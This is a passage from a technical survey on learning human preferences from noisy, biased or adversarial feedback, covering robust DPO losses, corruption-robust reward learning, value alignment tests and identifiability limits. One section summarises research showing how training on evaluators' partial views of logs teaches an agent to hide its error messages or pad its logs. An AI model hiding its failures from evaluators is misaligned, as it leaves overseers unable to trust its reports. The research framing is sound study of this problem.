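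Ten drafts can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. If every response is correct, the method needs at most 21 corrections, whereas a learner that only made each suggested swap might need 45. If 5% of responses are wrong, the main term of Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe's bound is 29, though the smaller terms matter for a list this short.

The framework doesn't work if the user may suggest swapping any two items in a ranking, and *The Complexity of Interactively Learning a Stable Matching by Trial and Error* (2020) gives another interactive search problem that the framework can't represent. Working out what to propose next can also be slow, because contradictory corrections no longer define a partial order.

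A user may also overlook a mistake and say nothing. *Provable Advantage in Quantum PAC Learning* (2023) handles this by repeating the check until a counterexample is found, with a limit on the total number of checks. If the learner reaches the limit, it has very probably spent more than two-thirds of its checks on hypotheses that were already accurate enough. The total grows only in proportion to T + log(1/δ), where T is the number of checks a perfect teacher would need. The method requires each repetition to give the user a new chance of spotting the mistake.

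False counterexamples can also be persistent. The algorithm by Bisht and colleagues that tolerates lies about single cases also tolerates such counterexamples, for the same classes of rules, including monotone DNF. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* describes the model as one where the user may wrongly object to the hypothesis over at most ℓ different cases. The limit doesn't cover false approvals.

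### Waiting for complaints

Developers often release a system, wait for users to report mistakes, and release a corrected version. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) treats each release as an equivalence query. Unlike in Angluin's model, users may accept a hypothesis that is good enough but not exactly right, and users do not choose the least helpful counterexample.

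Instead, the choice of counterexample must be symmetric, meaning that it would stay the same if the hypothesis and the target changed places. Choosing a random disagreement meets this condition, and so does choosing the simplest one. In the earlier example of a million rules that each permit a single action, a learner that may propose only those rules may need 999,999 proposals if it gets the least helpful counterexamples. A wrong proposal disagrees with the target on just two actions, the one it permits and the one it should permit. A random counterexample is therefore the right action half the time, so with random counterexamples the learner needs about three proposals on average.

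A similar argument works for any list of candidates when counterexamples are random. The learner proposes the candidate that most often agrees with the majority of those remaining. Where the proposal and the target differ, at most one of them can agree with the majority. The proposal agrees with the majority at least as often as the target does overall, so the target must be outside the majority in at least half of the cases where they differ. A counterexample from one of these cases eliminates at least half the remaining candidates. Finding the target among a million candidates therefore takes at most about 40 counterexamples on average.

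Braverman and colleagues also consider users who say that an answer is wrong but don't give the right one. This makes no difference for yes/no rules, but an assistant that sorts messages into k folders may need on the order of k log k times as many corrections.

All these counterexamples must still be correct, and real users may complain about one kind of error more than the other. They notice when an assistant does something they didn't want, but may never mention an action it could have taken and didn't. In the million-rule example, such users would report only the wrongly permitted action each time, and the learner could again need as many as 999,999 proposals. Acceptance is also weak evidence about rare cases. If complaints concern random cases and the first arrives after 500 actions, the error rate is probably around one in 500.

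### A driving test for values

Checking whether a system has the right values might take fewer questions than learning those values. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) proposed a test in which the person asks the questions and the robot answers. They call a robot aligned if, from any starting situation, its behaviour is at most a chosen amount worse than the best possible under the person's own reward function.

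The exact test assumes that the robot always maximizes some reward, and that this reward and the person's are weighted sums of the same known features. Each comparison between the person's best action and a worse one puts a condition on the robot's weights. Many of these conditions follow from others, so the test can skip them. In one example, a robot has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. It is enough to check whether the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and whether it would rather walk on land than in water.

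Brown and colleagues also proved that two specially built environments are enough to verify approximate alignment across infinitely many others with the same states and rewards. However, the tester has to see the robot's complete policy in both environments, meaning what it would do in every state. The tester can't prove exact alignment by observing single actions, because a robot that acts well once may act differently the next time it is in the same situation.

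People usually can't write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's comparisons. In a driving simulator, they collected 100 comparisons from a simulated person and reduced them to a six-question test that classified every robot in the evaluation correctly. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's comparisons was 72% accurate.

Human errors may account for part of that gap. If a person gets 5% of comparisons wrong, 100 comparisons will almost certainly include a mistake. Dropping questions whose answers follow from the others won't remove the mistake, since a wrong answer can't follow from correct ones. A robot with exactly the right values would then fail the test. Brown and colleagues' approximate test can leave out pairs whose estimated values are close, which should help because people make most of their mistakes on those pairs. The test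 also assumes that the robot's answers match its behaviour.

*Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a dissertation on mobile robots, discusses this test but uses a different method in each project to verify the behaviours it teaches. It also describes a 2022 study that found major flaws in reward functions people had designed for self-driving cars and proposed eight sanity checks for catching them.

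## How well do reward-learning methods tolerate wrong comparisons?

Developers who train language models on human comparisons usually fit one reward model to the pooled answers of many annotators, choosing the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. For each comparison, this means making the following loss as small as possible:

L = −ln σ(u(chosen) − u(rejected))

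Here σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, which turns a utility gap into a probability, and ln is the natural logarithm. A second stage uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-utility responses, with a penalty of strength β for departing from its starting behaviour.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the two stages. Under the penalty, the optimal model multiplies the starting probability of a reply with utility u by an amount proportional to e^(u/β), so the utility gap between two replies can be calculated from how much training changed their probabilities. If β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of one reply and halved that of another, the implied gap is 0.5 × ln 4, or 0.69, which means a 67% chance that an annotator prefers the first reply. DPO adjusts the language model until these implied chances fit the recorded comparisons.

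Reward-learning methods work from a fixed set of answers, so they cannot repeat a question whose answer looks suspicious, as a search for a spending limit can. In their basic form, they treat a wrong comparison like any other.

### What random flips do to the utilities

Suppose each recorded answer has an independent chance p of being the reverse of what the annotator meant. If annotators really prefer A with probability P, the records will show A winning with probability

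Q = p + (1 − 2p)P

With unlimited data, DPO then learns a utility gap of ln(Q/(1 − Q)) instead of ln(P/(1 − P)), as *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows. The table gives the result for p = 16%.

| True gap | True chance of winning | Recorded chance | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 66% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 88% | 76% | 1.15 |
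| 3 | 95% | 81% | 1.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 84% | 1.62 |

No learned gap can exceed 1.66, because even a response that should always win will lose 16% of the time. Large gaps shrink by a greater proportion than small ones, so a developer cannot fully compensate by lowering β. As a result, the learned gap between responses A and C no longer equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

This can even reverse a ranking. Suppose drafts A, B, C and D have utilities of 4, 3.8, 2 and 0, and annotators compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. The learner puts A 1.57 above D. It also puts C 1.15 above D and B 1.06 above C, so B ends up 2.21 above D and ranks ahead of A. Comparing every pair equally often would correct the mistake, but collecting more answers about the same three pairs would not.

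### Subtracting the flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove this distortion by changing the loss. If L is the ordinary loss for the recorded answer and L′ is the loss for the opposite answer, their method minimizes

((1 − p)L − pL′) / (1 − 2p)

Suppose the model scores the better response two units higher. The ordinary loss is 0.13 for a correct answer and 2.13 for a reversed one. If a share p = 16% of answers are reversed, the corrected loss is −0.34 for a correct answer and 2.60 for a reversed one. These average to 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss with no reversed answers. The two match for any gap in scores because (1 − p)² − p² equals 1 − 2p. Jackson and colleagues used the same idea to correct the share of actions that a user permits.

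A popular alternative, label smoothing, adds a little of the loss for the opposite answer instead of subtracting it. This makes the model less confident, but it also shrinks reward gaps that the flipped answers have already shrunk. At p = 16%, flips reduce a true gap of 2 to 1.15, and smoothing reduces it further to 0.74.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned weights is at most on the order of

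(1 / (1 − 2p)) × √(d/n)

for n comparisons and d weights. Reaching a given accuracy therefore takes 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many comparisons as it would without flips, which is about twice as many at p = 16%, six times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

This guarantee applies to models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, which for a language model means training only the last layer. The starting model's responses must also vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature. For neural networks in general, the bound includes a term that doesn't shrink with more data.

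The proof also assumes a limit on the size of the weights, and without one the corrected loss may have no minimum. If each pair appears only once in the data, a flexible model can keep lowering the loss by widening the reward gap in favor of the option recorded as preferred, even if the record is wrong.

### When the flip rate is wrong

The corrected loss needs an estimate of the error rate p. If the true rate is 16% and the developer assumes 8%, the loss corrects only part of the error, and a true gap of 2 is estimated as 1.44. Overestimating p is worse. If the true rate is 8% and the developer assumes 16%, a true gap of 2 is estimated as 3.5, and the estimate for any true gap above about 2.25 grows without limit. A low estimate of p is therefore the cautious choice here, unlike in the stopping rules for noisy search, where a high estimate was.

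A developer who estimates p from a retest can easily set it too high, because the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for some of the inconsistency that a retest measures. On the controversial kidney choices, for example, people departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time. The model can explain this by narrower utility gaps, with hardly any flips. A developer who took 14% as the flip rate would calculate the true preference for the usual answer as (0.86 − 0.14)/(1 − 0.28), or 100%, which implies an infinite utility gap for a choice that people found difficult.

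Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that p is known, but in practice they tune it by trial. A rate of 10% worked best of the four they tried on a set of dialogues in which people had chosen the more helpful or harmless response. Im and Li (2025) report in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that estimates of the noise in the same data exceed 25%. Disagreement over close calls might explain part of the difference.

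A single error rate may not fit every comparison. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. The method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped while it trains the language model.

Another approach avoids estimating the rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use a loss ℓ for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is always the same constant K, where z is the utility gap in favour of the chosen response. The expected loss with flips is then

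(1 − p)ℓ(z) + pℓ(−z) = (1 − 2p)ℓ(z) + pK

The flips rescale the loss and add a constant, so the same utilities minimize it for any p below one half. The tradeoff is that the learner doesn't learn how large the gaps between utilities are. Nishimori and colleagues prove that getting the order of the responses right is enough to improve on the starting model, but they don't prove how large the improvement is. An assistant deciding whether a small saving justifies a 1% risk of losing a file needs to know the size of the gaps as well as the order.

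They extend the result to annotators who err more often when the first response is better than when the second is, because randomly swapping the two positions averages out the difference. Their example is an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over an older model's, but swapping positions doesn't remove that bias, because it depends on which model wrote the answer. If the older model's answer is better 60% of the time and the annotator wrongly gives 40% of those wins to GPT-4, the older model will win only 36% of the recorded comparisons.

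### Experiments with flipped labels

The corrected loss does very well when the flips match its assumptions. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of which they reversed at random. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews. With the flips, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, label smoothing 0.83 and the corrected loss 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO with clean comparisons. By the formula above, 10,000 comparisons with 40% flips are equivalent to about 400 clean ones, which was evidently enough for such a simple task. The researchers had removed close comparisons beforehand, so nearly all the noise came from the flips.

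The differences were smaller on the dialogues labelled by people. The corrected loss improved the win rate of a larger model, Llama-2-7B, by 51% over its starting point, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for label smoothing.

Ordinary methods can also tolerate many flipped labels if the model separates preferred and rejected cases clearly enough. Im and Li prove that, with well-separated cases and enough data, the error on new pairs stays near zero until the flip rate approaches 50%. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and two related methods on statements about an AI's wishes, flipping 0% to 50% of the labels. Accuracy held up at much higher flip rates for statements about "willingness to make acausal trades" than for those about a "desire to remove safety precautions", which the model separated less clearly. Their analysis assumes random flips and training too short for the model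 to memorize individual mistakes.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of a reward model's training labels with arbitrary ones. If the labels were yes/no, replacing half of them at random would make about a quarter wrong. The model's average accuracy on the RewardBench test fell from 84% to 76%, but its safety scores held up better than the average, so safety questions aren't always the most sensitive to wrong labels. How clearly the model can tell good responses from bad seems to matter more than the topic.

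Other methods try to identify the wrong labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) starts with ordinary DPO and then compares each label with how the model currently scores the two responses. If the scores strongly contradict the label, training partly reverses it. If the scores are close, training discourages a large gap between them. The table shows how often another reward model, used as a judge, scored the resulting model's responses above those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. The base model was Qwen2.5-1.5B. ROPO filters out suspicious pairs and uses a loss designed for noisy labels, and Dr.DPO adjusts how much each pair counts.

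| Labels flipped | PLC-DPO | ROPO | Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 56% | 51% |
| 10% | 66% | 55% | 46% |
| 20% | 71% | 65% | 43% |
| 30% | 62% | 57% | 34% |

PLC-DPO and ROPO both did better with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%. More noise shouldn't help, and the test has only 80 prompts, so the improvement is probably due to chance. Dr.DPO's decline is too large to be explained by chance.

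Correcting labels also worked better than giving doubtful pairs less weight. Without label reversal, PLC-DPO's average win rate on four tests fell from 59% to 52%, and a version that only reduced weights reached 53%. ROPO, a filtering method, almost matched PLC-DPO when both were trained on one dataset with its original labels. But across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, ROPO averaged 47%, slightly worse than ordinary DPO, while PLC-DPO averaged 60%. Cho and colleagues also tested rDPO, which is the usual name for Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss, but they credit it to a different paper, so it is unclear whether they tested that loss.

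PLC-DPO has no proof of when its corrections are right. With 20% of labels flipped, it gave a randomly chosen flipped pair a higher flip score than an unflipped one 73% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. It also relies on the judgment of the model it is training. If most annotators mistake length for quality, the model will learn the same mistake and may then override the labels of the few who judged correctly.

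*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested a simple bias by flipping labels so that shorter responses tended to win. Its method gives less weight to pairs whose predicted preference could easily be reversed by a small change to the model, and it outperformed methods designed to handle noise. But the experimenters added the bias to data that otherwise contained the right answers. When annotators all share a bias, their answers may contain no evidence of the right ones.

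### A budget of arbitrary corruptions

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues let an adversary alter up to a fraction ε of the comparisons by changing the answers, the options or both. Their learner fits utilities to all the data, drops the fraction ε of answers that are least likely under that fit, refits, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

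When the data cover some features poorly, the method also keeps a set of plausible utility functions. It compares each behaviour with a reference behaviour under every function in the set, then chooses the one with the best worst-case result. This makes the learner less likely to choose a behaviour merely because a few corrupted answers favoured it.

More comparisons don't remove the remaining loss, which depends on how well the original data cover the features that matter. With thorough coverage, the bound on this loss is nearly proportional to the corrupted share ε, so reducing ε to a tenth reduces the bound almost tenfold. Under two weaker coverage assumptions, the bound is proportional to √ε or, for small ε, to the fourth root of ε, and the same reduction divides it by about 3.2 or 1.8.

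Dropping unlikely answers also discards honest ones. When the true reward gap between two responses is 3, annotators pick the worse one about 5% of the time. If the learner drops that 5%, the better response appears to win every time, and only the limit on the weights keeps the estimated gap finite.

The guarantees assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features and that the effects of actions are similarly simple. They can also require very large datasets. For the fourth-root result, the number of comparisons must grow with d⁵/ε³, where d is the number of features and ε is the corruption rate. With 20 features and 5% corruption, that is about 26 billion, before counting other factors. Mandal and colleagues tested their approach only in a simulated grid world.

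Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a learner that chooses which options to compare. In each of T rounds, it picks two options and the teacher says which is better. An adversary sees the options and the true answer, and may reverse up to C answers in total. The learner's regret is the utility it loses by offering options worse than the best one, added up over all rounds. With d features, the regret is at most on the order of

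(d√T + dC) / κ

where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns utility gaps into choice probabilities. They also prove that every learner must suffer regret of this order in some cases, so a cost proportional to C is unavoidable.

Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, so reversing 100 answers, or 1% of the total, doubles the bound. Over a million rounds, reversing 0.1% doubles it. If the adversary can reverse a fixed share of the answers, the average loss per round never falls to zero.

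The learner limits the damage from false answers by giving less weight to answers about combinations of features it has little data on. A single answer about such a combination can change the estimate a great deal, so a false one does the most harm there. These answers are also the most useful to an active learner, so protecting against an adversary reduces the benefit of choosing questions well.

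For the Bradley–Terry curve, κ is about 1/150 if utility gaps can be as large as 5. A refined method removes κ from the part of the bound that grows fastest with T. However, κ remains in the part due to corruption, because the adversary can reverse answers to comparisons where one option is much better and an honest answer would rarely favor the other.

The learner also has to set a limit on C in advance. If C stays below the limit, the bound holds with the limit in place of C. If C exceeds it, Di and colleagues guarantee only that regret grows no faster than T, which is no better than choosing badly in every round. A limit of about √T adds little to the regret when nobody corrupts anything, but a learner that is nearly optimal without corruption can't also keep its average regret per round shrinking if C can be much larger than √T.

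### Choosing what to ask

Asking for comparisons instead of ratings doesn't guarantee better results. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) consider annotators whose average rating is the square of the true reward. On average, they rate rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 as 0.01 and 0.04, which preserves the order but makes the difference harder to detect. Comparisons have a provable advantage over such ratings if errors in the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model. The advantage disappears if both kinds of answer are equally biased and uncertain. The case for comparisons therefore depends on evidence that people make them more accurately than they give ratings.

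Active learning can also come with guarantees when the teacher shows the learner what to do. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), the learner chooses a starting situation and the teacher demonstrates a sequence of actions from there. The teacher is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The learner picks the situation where a demonstration should reveal most about whether its current choices are much worse than the best available. It stops when, with a chosen level of confidence, its behaviour is within a chosen distance of the best possible.

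An earlier method instead requested demonstrations in the situations where the teacher's actions were hardest to predict. If two actions are equally good, the teacher's choice between them never becomes predictable, so that method could keep requesting the same useless demonstration. The nearest-tie method can likewise keep requesting the same useless comparison.

Bajgar and colleagues prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations, but their learner must be given the teacher's noise level. It calculates its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible rewards, so a wrong noise level could make it stop too early. They tested it in small grid worlds, where it was given the effects of every action in advance.

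## What can no number of questions recover?

Suppose an assistant can write replies in style A or style B and asks its user which one they prefer. The user says B every time it asks. Someone who prefers B and reports truthfully would give these answers, but so would someone who prefers A and always misreports. If half of all people prefer each style and 99% report truthfully, the chance that this user prefers B is 99% after the first answer and still 99% after the thousandth. Asking "do you say what you mean?" doesn't help, because both kinds of user will say yes.

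A target is identifiable if unlimited answers would recover it, because different targets produce different patterns of answers. The preference for A or B isn't identifiable unless the learner can rule out one kind of user. Random errors raise the same difficulty, because a person who prefers A and errs 84% of the time chooses B exactly as often as one who prefers B and errs 16% of the time. Asking the question again doesn't distinguish them, since both change their answer 27% of the time. The methods for random errors avoid this problem by assuming that the teacher is right more often than wrong. LearnAnyway avoids it by assuming a limited number of lies and a truthful check.

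### Values and biases can explain the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They assume that the learner sees only the actions but already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help. Answering a question is also an action, so the argument covers answers too.

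Suppose a user lets the assistant archive newsletters but not empty the trash. At least four explanations fit.

| What the user wants | How the user answers |
|---|---|
| newsletters archived, trash kept | in the way that gets what they want |
| nothing in particular | in this way, whatever they want |
| to give exactly these answers | in the way they most want to answer |
| newsletters kept, trash emptied | in the way that gets the opposite of what they want |

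Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Whatever the learner does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program also determines the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour alone. The second and third explanations add only a line or two to that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The fourth adds two minus signs to the first, one for the reward and one for the planner, so those two are about equally simple.

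These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the simplest ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number influences what a person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less influence on what they will pay for wine. Even if they are wrong, simplicity can't separate the first explanation from the fourth.

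### What the learner has to assume

People often infer each other's wishes and agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by arguing that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, but a developer can build them in.

The most basic assumption is that people are fairly competent at getting what they want, which rules out the fourth explanation. Psychology can supply more specific assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes people underestimate how long tasks take can infer that the student wanted to finish on time, whereas one that attributes the missed deadline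 to a preference for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away whichever reward they like better, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for their favourite, which reveals their preference. Knowing the type of bias helps a great deal even when the learner is wrong about its strength, but treating a biased person's errors as random noise can make the inferences much less accurate.

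Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could instead work out the biases from data. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving through mazes, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, and trained a neural network to imitate their planning. The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner collected when it pursued the goals each method had inferred. The last three methods assumed that a person has the same biases in every maze.

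| What the learner assumed about the person | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| plans well, apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| has unknown biases, with known goals in 7,000 of 8,000 mazes | 89.5% |
| has unknown biases, but plans almost perfectly | 86.4% |
| has unknown biases | 2.6% |

The last method scored 2.6% for every kind of person, which suggests that the goals it inferred had little to do with the person. Yet for people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the method that assumed almost perfect planning. A developer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what people wanted.

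Learning the biases also had a drawback, because the neural network planned imperfectly. With an exact model of planning, the learner reached 98% for people who planned perfectly, but only 9% for people who planned well and made random errors.

### Answers that are biased in some contexts

A teacher may be generally reliable but systematically wrong about certain topics. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) considers a teacher whose answers are biased in a fraction α of contexts. In these contexts, one of two actions is worth 1/2 + γ and the other 1/2 − γ, but the teacher picks the better one with probability only 1/2 − ε. In all other contexts, the actions are equally good and the answers are coin tosses. The learner has to find out which action is better in the biased contexts.

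Gaikwad's lower bound says that after Q questions, the learner may still choose wrongly with a probability of at least

½ e^(−8αQε²)

If α is 1% and ε is 10%, the minimum chance of error is 18% after 1,250 questions but only about 0.002% after 12,500. In the abstract, Gaikwad describes the result as requiring exponentially many samples, but in the formula the minimum chance of error falls exponentially as the number of questions grows. The bound rules out success only until the number of questions reaches the order of 1/(αε²).

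The paper also states that the learner must lose at least γ/5. This can't be true when biased contexts are rare, because choosing the wrong action in all of them loses only 2αγ, which is 0.02γ when α is 1%.

A second theorem introduces a "calibration oracle", which tells the learner whether a context is biased but not what the right answer is. The learner asks repeatedly about a context flagged as biased and chooses the action that wins more often. Gaikwad says this closes the gap, but the proof assumes that the answers still favour the better action despite the bias. Under the feedback rule used for the lower bound, the answers favour the worse action, so asking more questions only makes the learner more confident in the wrong choice.

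Under the feedback rule as written, the learner can eventually succeed without the oracle. The answers favour the worse of A and B, so a learner that knows they are reversed can choose the action that loses more often.

The problem becomes permanent if the direction of the bias is also unknown. Suppose that in one world A is better and the teacher's answers are usually wrong, while in another B is better and the answers are usually right. With ε at 10%, the teacher picks B 60% of the time in both worlds. The answers therefore have the same distribution in both, and no number of questions can distinguish the worlds. Always choosing the same action loses 2αγ in one of them, and choosing at random loses αγ in both.

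Flagging the biased contexts doesn't help here unless the flag also shows the direction of the bias. Gaikwad suggests that the learner could also use the flags to decide when to consult someone else, but this only helps if that person doesn't share the bias.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Most reward-learning methods assume a particular planner, usually one that chooses better options more often. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) show that, with unlimited data, a mistake in this assumption is harmless exactly when the person behaves as the model would expect of someone with equivalent preferences. Two people's preferences might count as equivalent, for example, if both would rank all possible courses of action in the same order.

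If a user's choices are twice as sensitive to utility as the model assumes, the learner doubles every utility gap but keeps the right order. A bias towards long drafts is worse because it can change the order. Suppose a short draft is worth 2 and a long one 1.5, but the user's bias adds 1 to the long one. The learner gives the long draft a utility of 2.5 and ranks it first. The user's answers fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so checking how well the model fits won't reveal the mistake.

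*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this analysis to learners with a wrong model of the environment. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that a very wide class of models can't guarantee accurate results if the person's behaviour departs from the model even slightly. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about the effects of actions or about how much the person discounts the future.

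Guarantees of this kind have to cover every possible small departure from the model, including very unnatural ones. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that when actions vary continuously, one can construct, for any set of recorded actions, a person who is extremely close to the model but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The construction alters the person's behaviour at precisely the recorded actions, which a real bias is unlikely to do.

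They also prove a more hopeful result for people whose behaviour responds smoothly to what they want. It excludes, for example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla but switches to vanilla when the chocolate gets better. If θ is the true set of reward weights and θ′ the inferred one, then on average

‖θ′ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the person's choices differ from the model's predictions, and c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Reducing D to a quarter halves the bound on the distance between the true and inferred weights, so improving the model of the person is worthwhile. But Hong and colleagues assume that a correct model would identify the reward, so their theorem doesn't help with the user who might be misreporting a preference for A.

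### When the teacher sees only part of what happened

People can also give misleading answers because they don't see everything an AI has done. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who judge a software agent by its log. If the agent tries to install a program and fails, the result is worth −5 to the user when the log shows an error message, and −6 when the agent hides the message, because the user then doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Not attempting the installation is worth 0, but leaves the same log as a hidden failure.

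A user who thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure values the log at −3 and prefers it to the error message. Training on these answers teaches the agent to hide its errors. The agent benefits from hiding them unless the user thinks that more than five in six silent logs hide a failure.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, a suspicious user may reward the agent for producing long logs that the user doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues call the earlier problem deceptive inflation and this one overjustification. They prove that if each situation always produces the same observation, and standard training with unlimited comparisons still produces suboptimal behaviour, at least one of the two occurs.

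A learner that knows what the evaluator believes can correct for some of this, but not always all of it. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and the user considers both equally likely. A user who values success at 6 with messages on and 2 with messages off will value the log at 4 on average, and so will a user whose values are 0 and 8. Both users give the same answers, but a learner that settles on the second set of values will teach the agent to suppress messages.

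In Lang and colleagues' tests with a simulated evaluator, standard training chose the wrong action in all four cases. Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs corrected three of them, but the researchers attribute one correction to luck because the answers still fit more than one set of values. When the answers do determine the values, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the result.

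It is difficult to write down everything an evaluator believes about a complex system, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) models only the features that evaluators think they see. The ambiguity disappears if this model is complete, meaning that beliefs about the features leave no part of the evaluator's values undetermined. A complete model doesn't have to match the evaluator's beliefs exactly, as long as it is rich enough to cover them. The paper proposes using large AI models to find such a model, but it is still only a hope that they can.

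The learner may also observe only part of the situation. An empty inbox looks the same whether the assistant archived the messages or deleted them, so a reward model given only the inbox must score both actions the same. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that a model which tracks the history and estimates the hidden situation can distinguish such cases. Errors in these estimates can grow over time, so the paper's guarantee requires conditions that limit them.

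### What makes the target recoverable

Questions with known answers can reveal which way a teacher's errors go. In the version of Gaikwad's example where the direction of the bias is unknown, suppose the learner has flagged the biased contexts and knows the better action in some of them. With ε at 10%, about 65 questions with known answers are enough to tell, with 95% confidence, whether the teacher is usually right or usually wrong. The learner has to assume that the teacher errs in the same way on these questions as on the others. A teacher who recognises the test questions and answers them more carefully will seem more reliable than they are.

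Several teachers who share a target but err independently can reveal one another's error rates, even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose three overseers answer the same yes/no questions. The first and second agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. If p₁ is the first overseer's error rate, then

(1 − 2p₁)² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

where each number on the right is twice the rate of agreement, minus 1. The first overseer's error rate is therefore either 10% or 90%. The other two err either 20% and 30% of the time, or 80% and 70%. The learner still has to assume that the overseers are usually right, because three people who usually get it wrong would agree just as often. If they share a bias, the calculation will make them look more accurate than they are.

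The learner can also look for evidence of the person's interests beyond their answers. Lang and colleagues suggest showing evaluators the full record in some cases, although this takes more effort, and combining those judgements with easier ones based on partial information. This assumes that people can understand the full record.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking inside the decision process. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money, having worked out from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, having concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action fits both explanations, but the steps of her reasoning would distinguish them. To read those steps, the learner must know what each part of the process represents, which is much harder with a human brain than with a labelled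 computer program.

For an email assistant, the most practical evidence of a user's preferences may be what the user does after the assistant acts. A user who restores a deleted message probably didn't want it deleted. Even this inference assumes the user has some ability to act on their wishes, because a user who always acted against them would restore exactly the messages they wanted deleted.

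## What if one teacher gains by answering falsely?

A user who slightly prefers short replies may reject every long draft, even the good ones, to make sure the assistant learns this preference. A customer may refuse a price they would gladly pay, hoping for a lower one next time. Both are answering strategically, but the user wants the learner to find their true preference, while the customer wants it to infer a false one.

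### Answers meant to teach

A teacher who knows the target can often convey it faster than a learner can find it. A learner needs 20 questions to find one of a million possible spending limits, but a user can convey it with two examples: "$30 is fine, $31 isn't." Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, studied this advantage for a robot that learns from pairs of options. A question chosen by the learner yields at most one bit on average. A teacher may be able to pick a pair that eliminates three-quarters of the remaining possibilities, which yields two bits. In their simulations, learning a preference over 20 features took about 32 rounds when the robot chose the pairs and 16 when an ideal teacher did.

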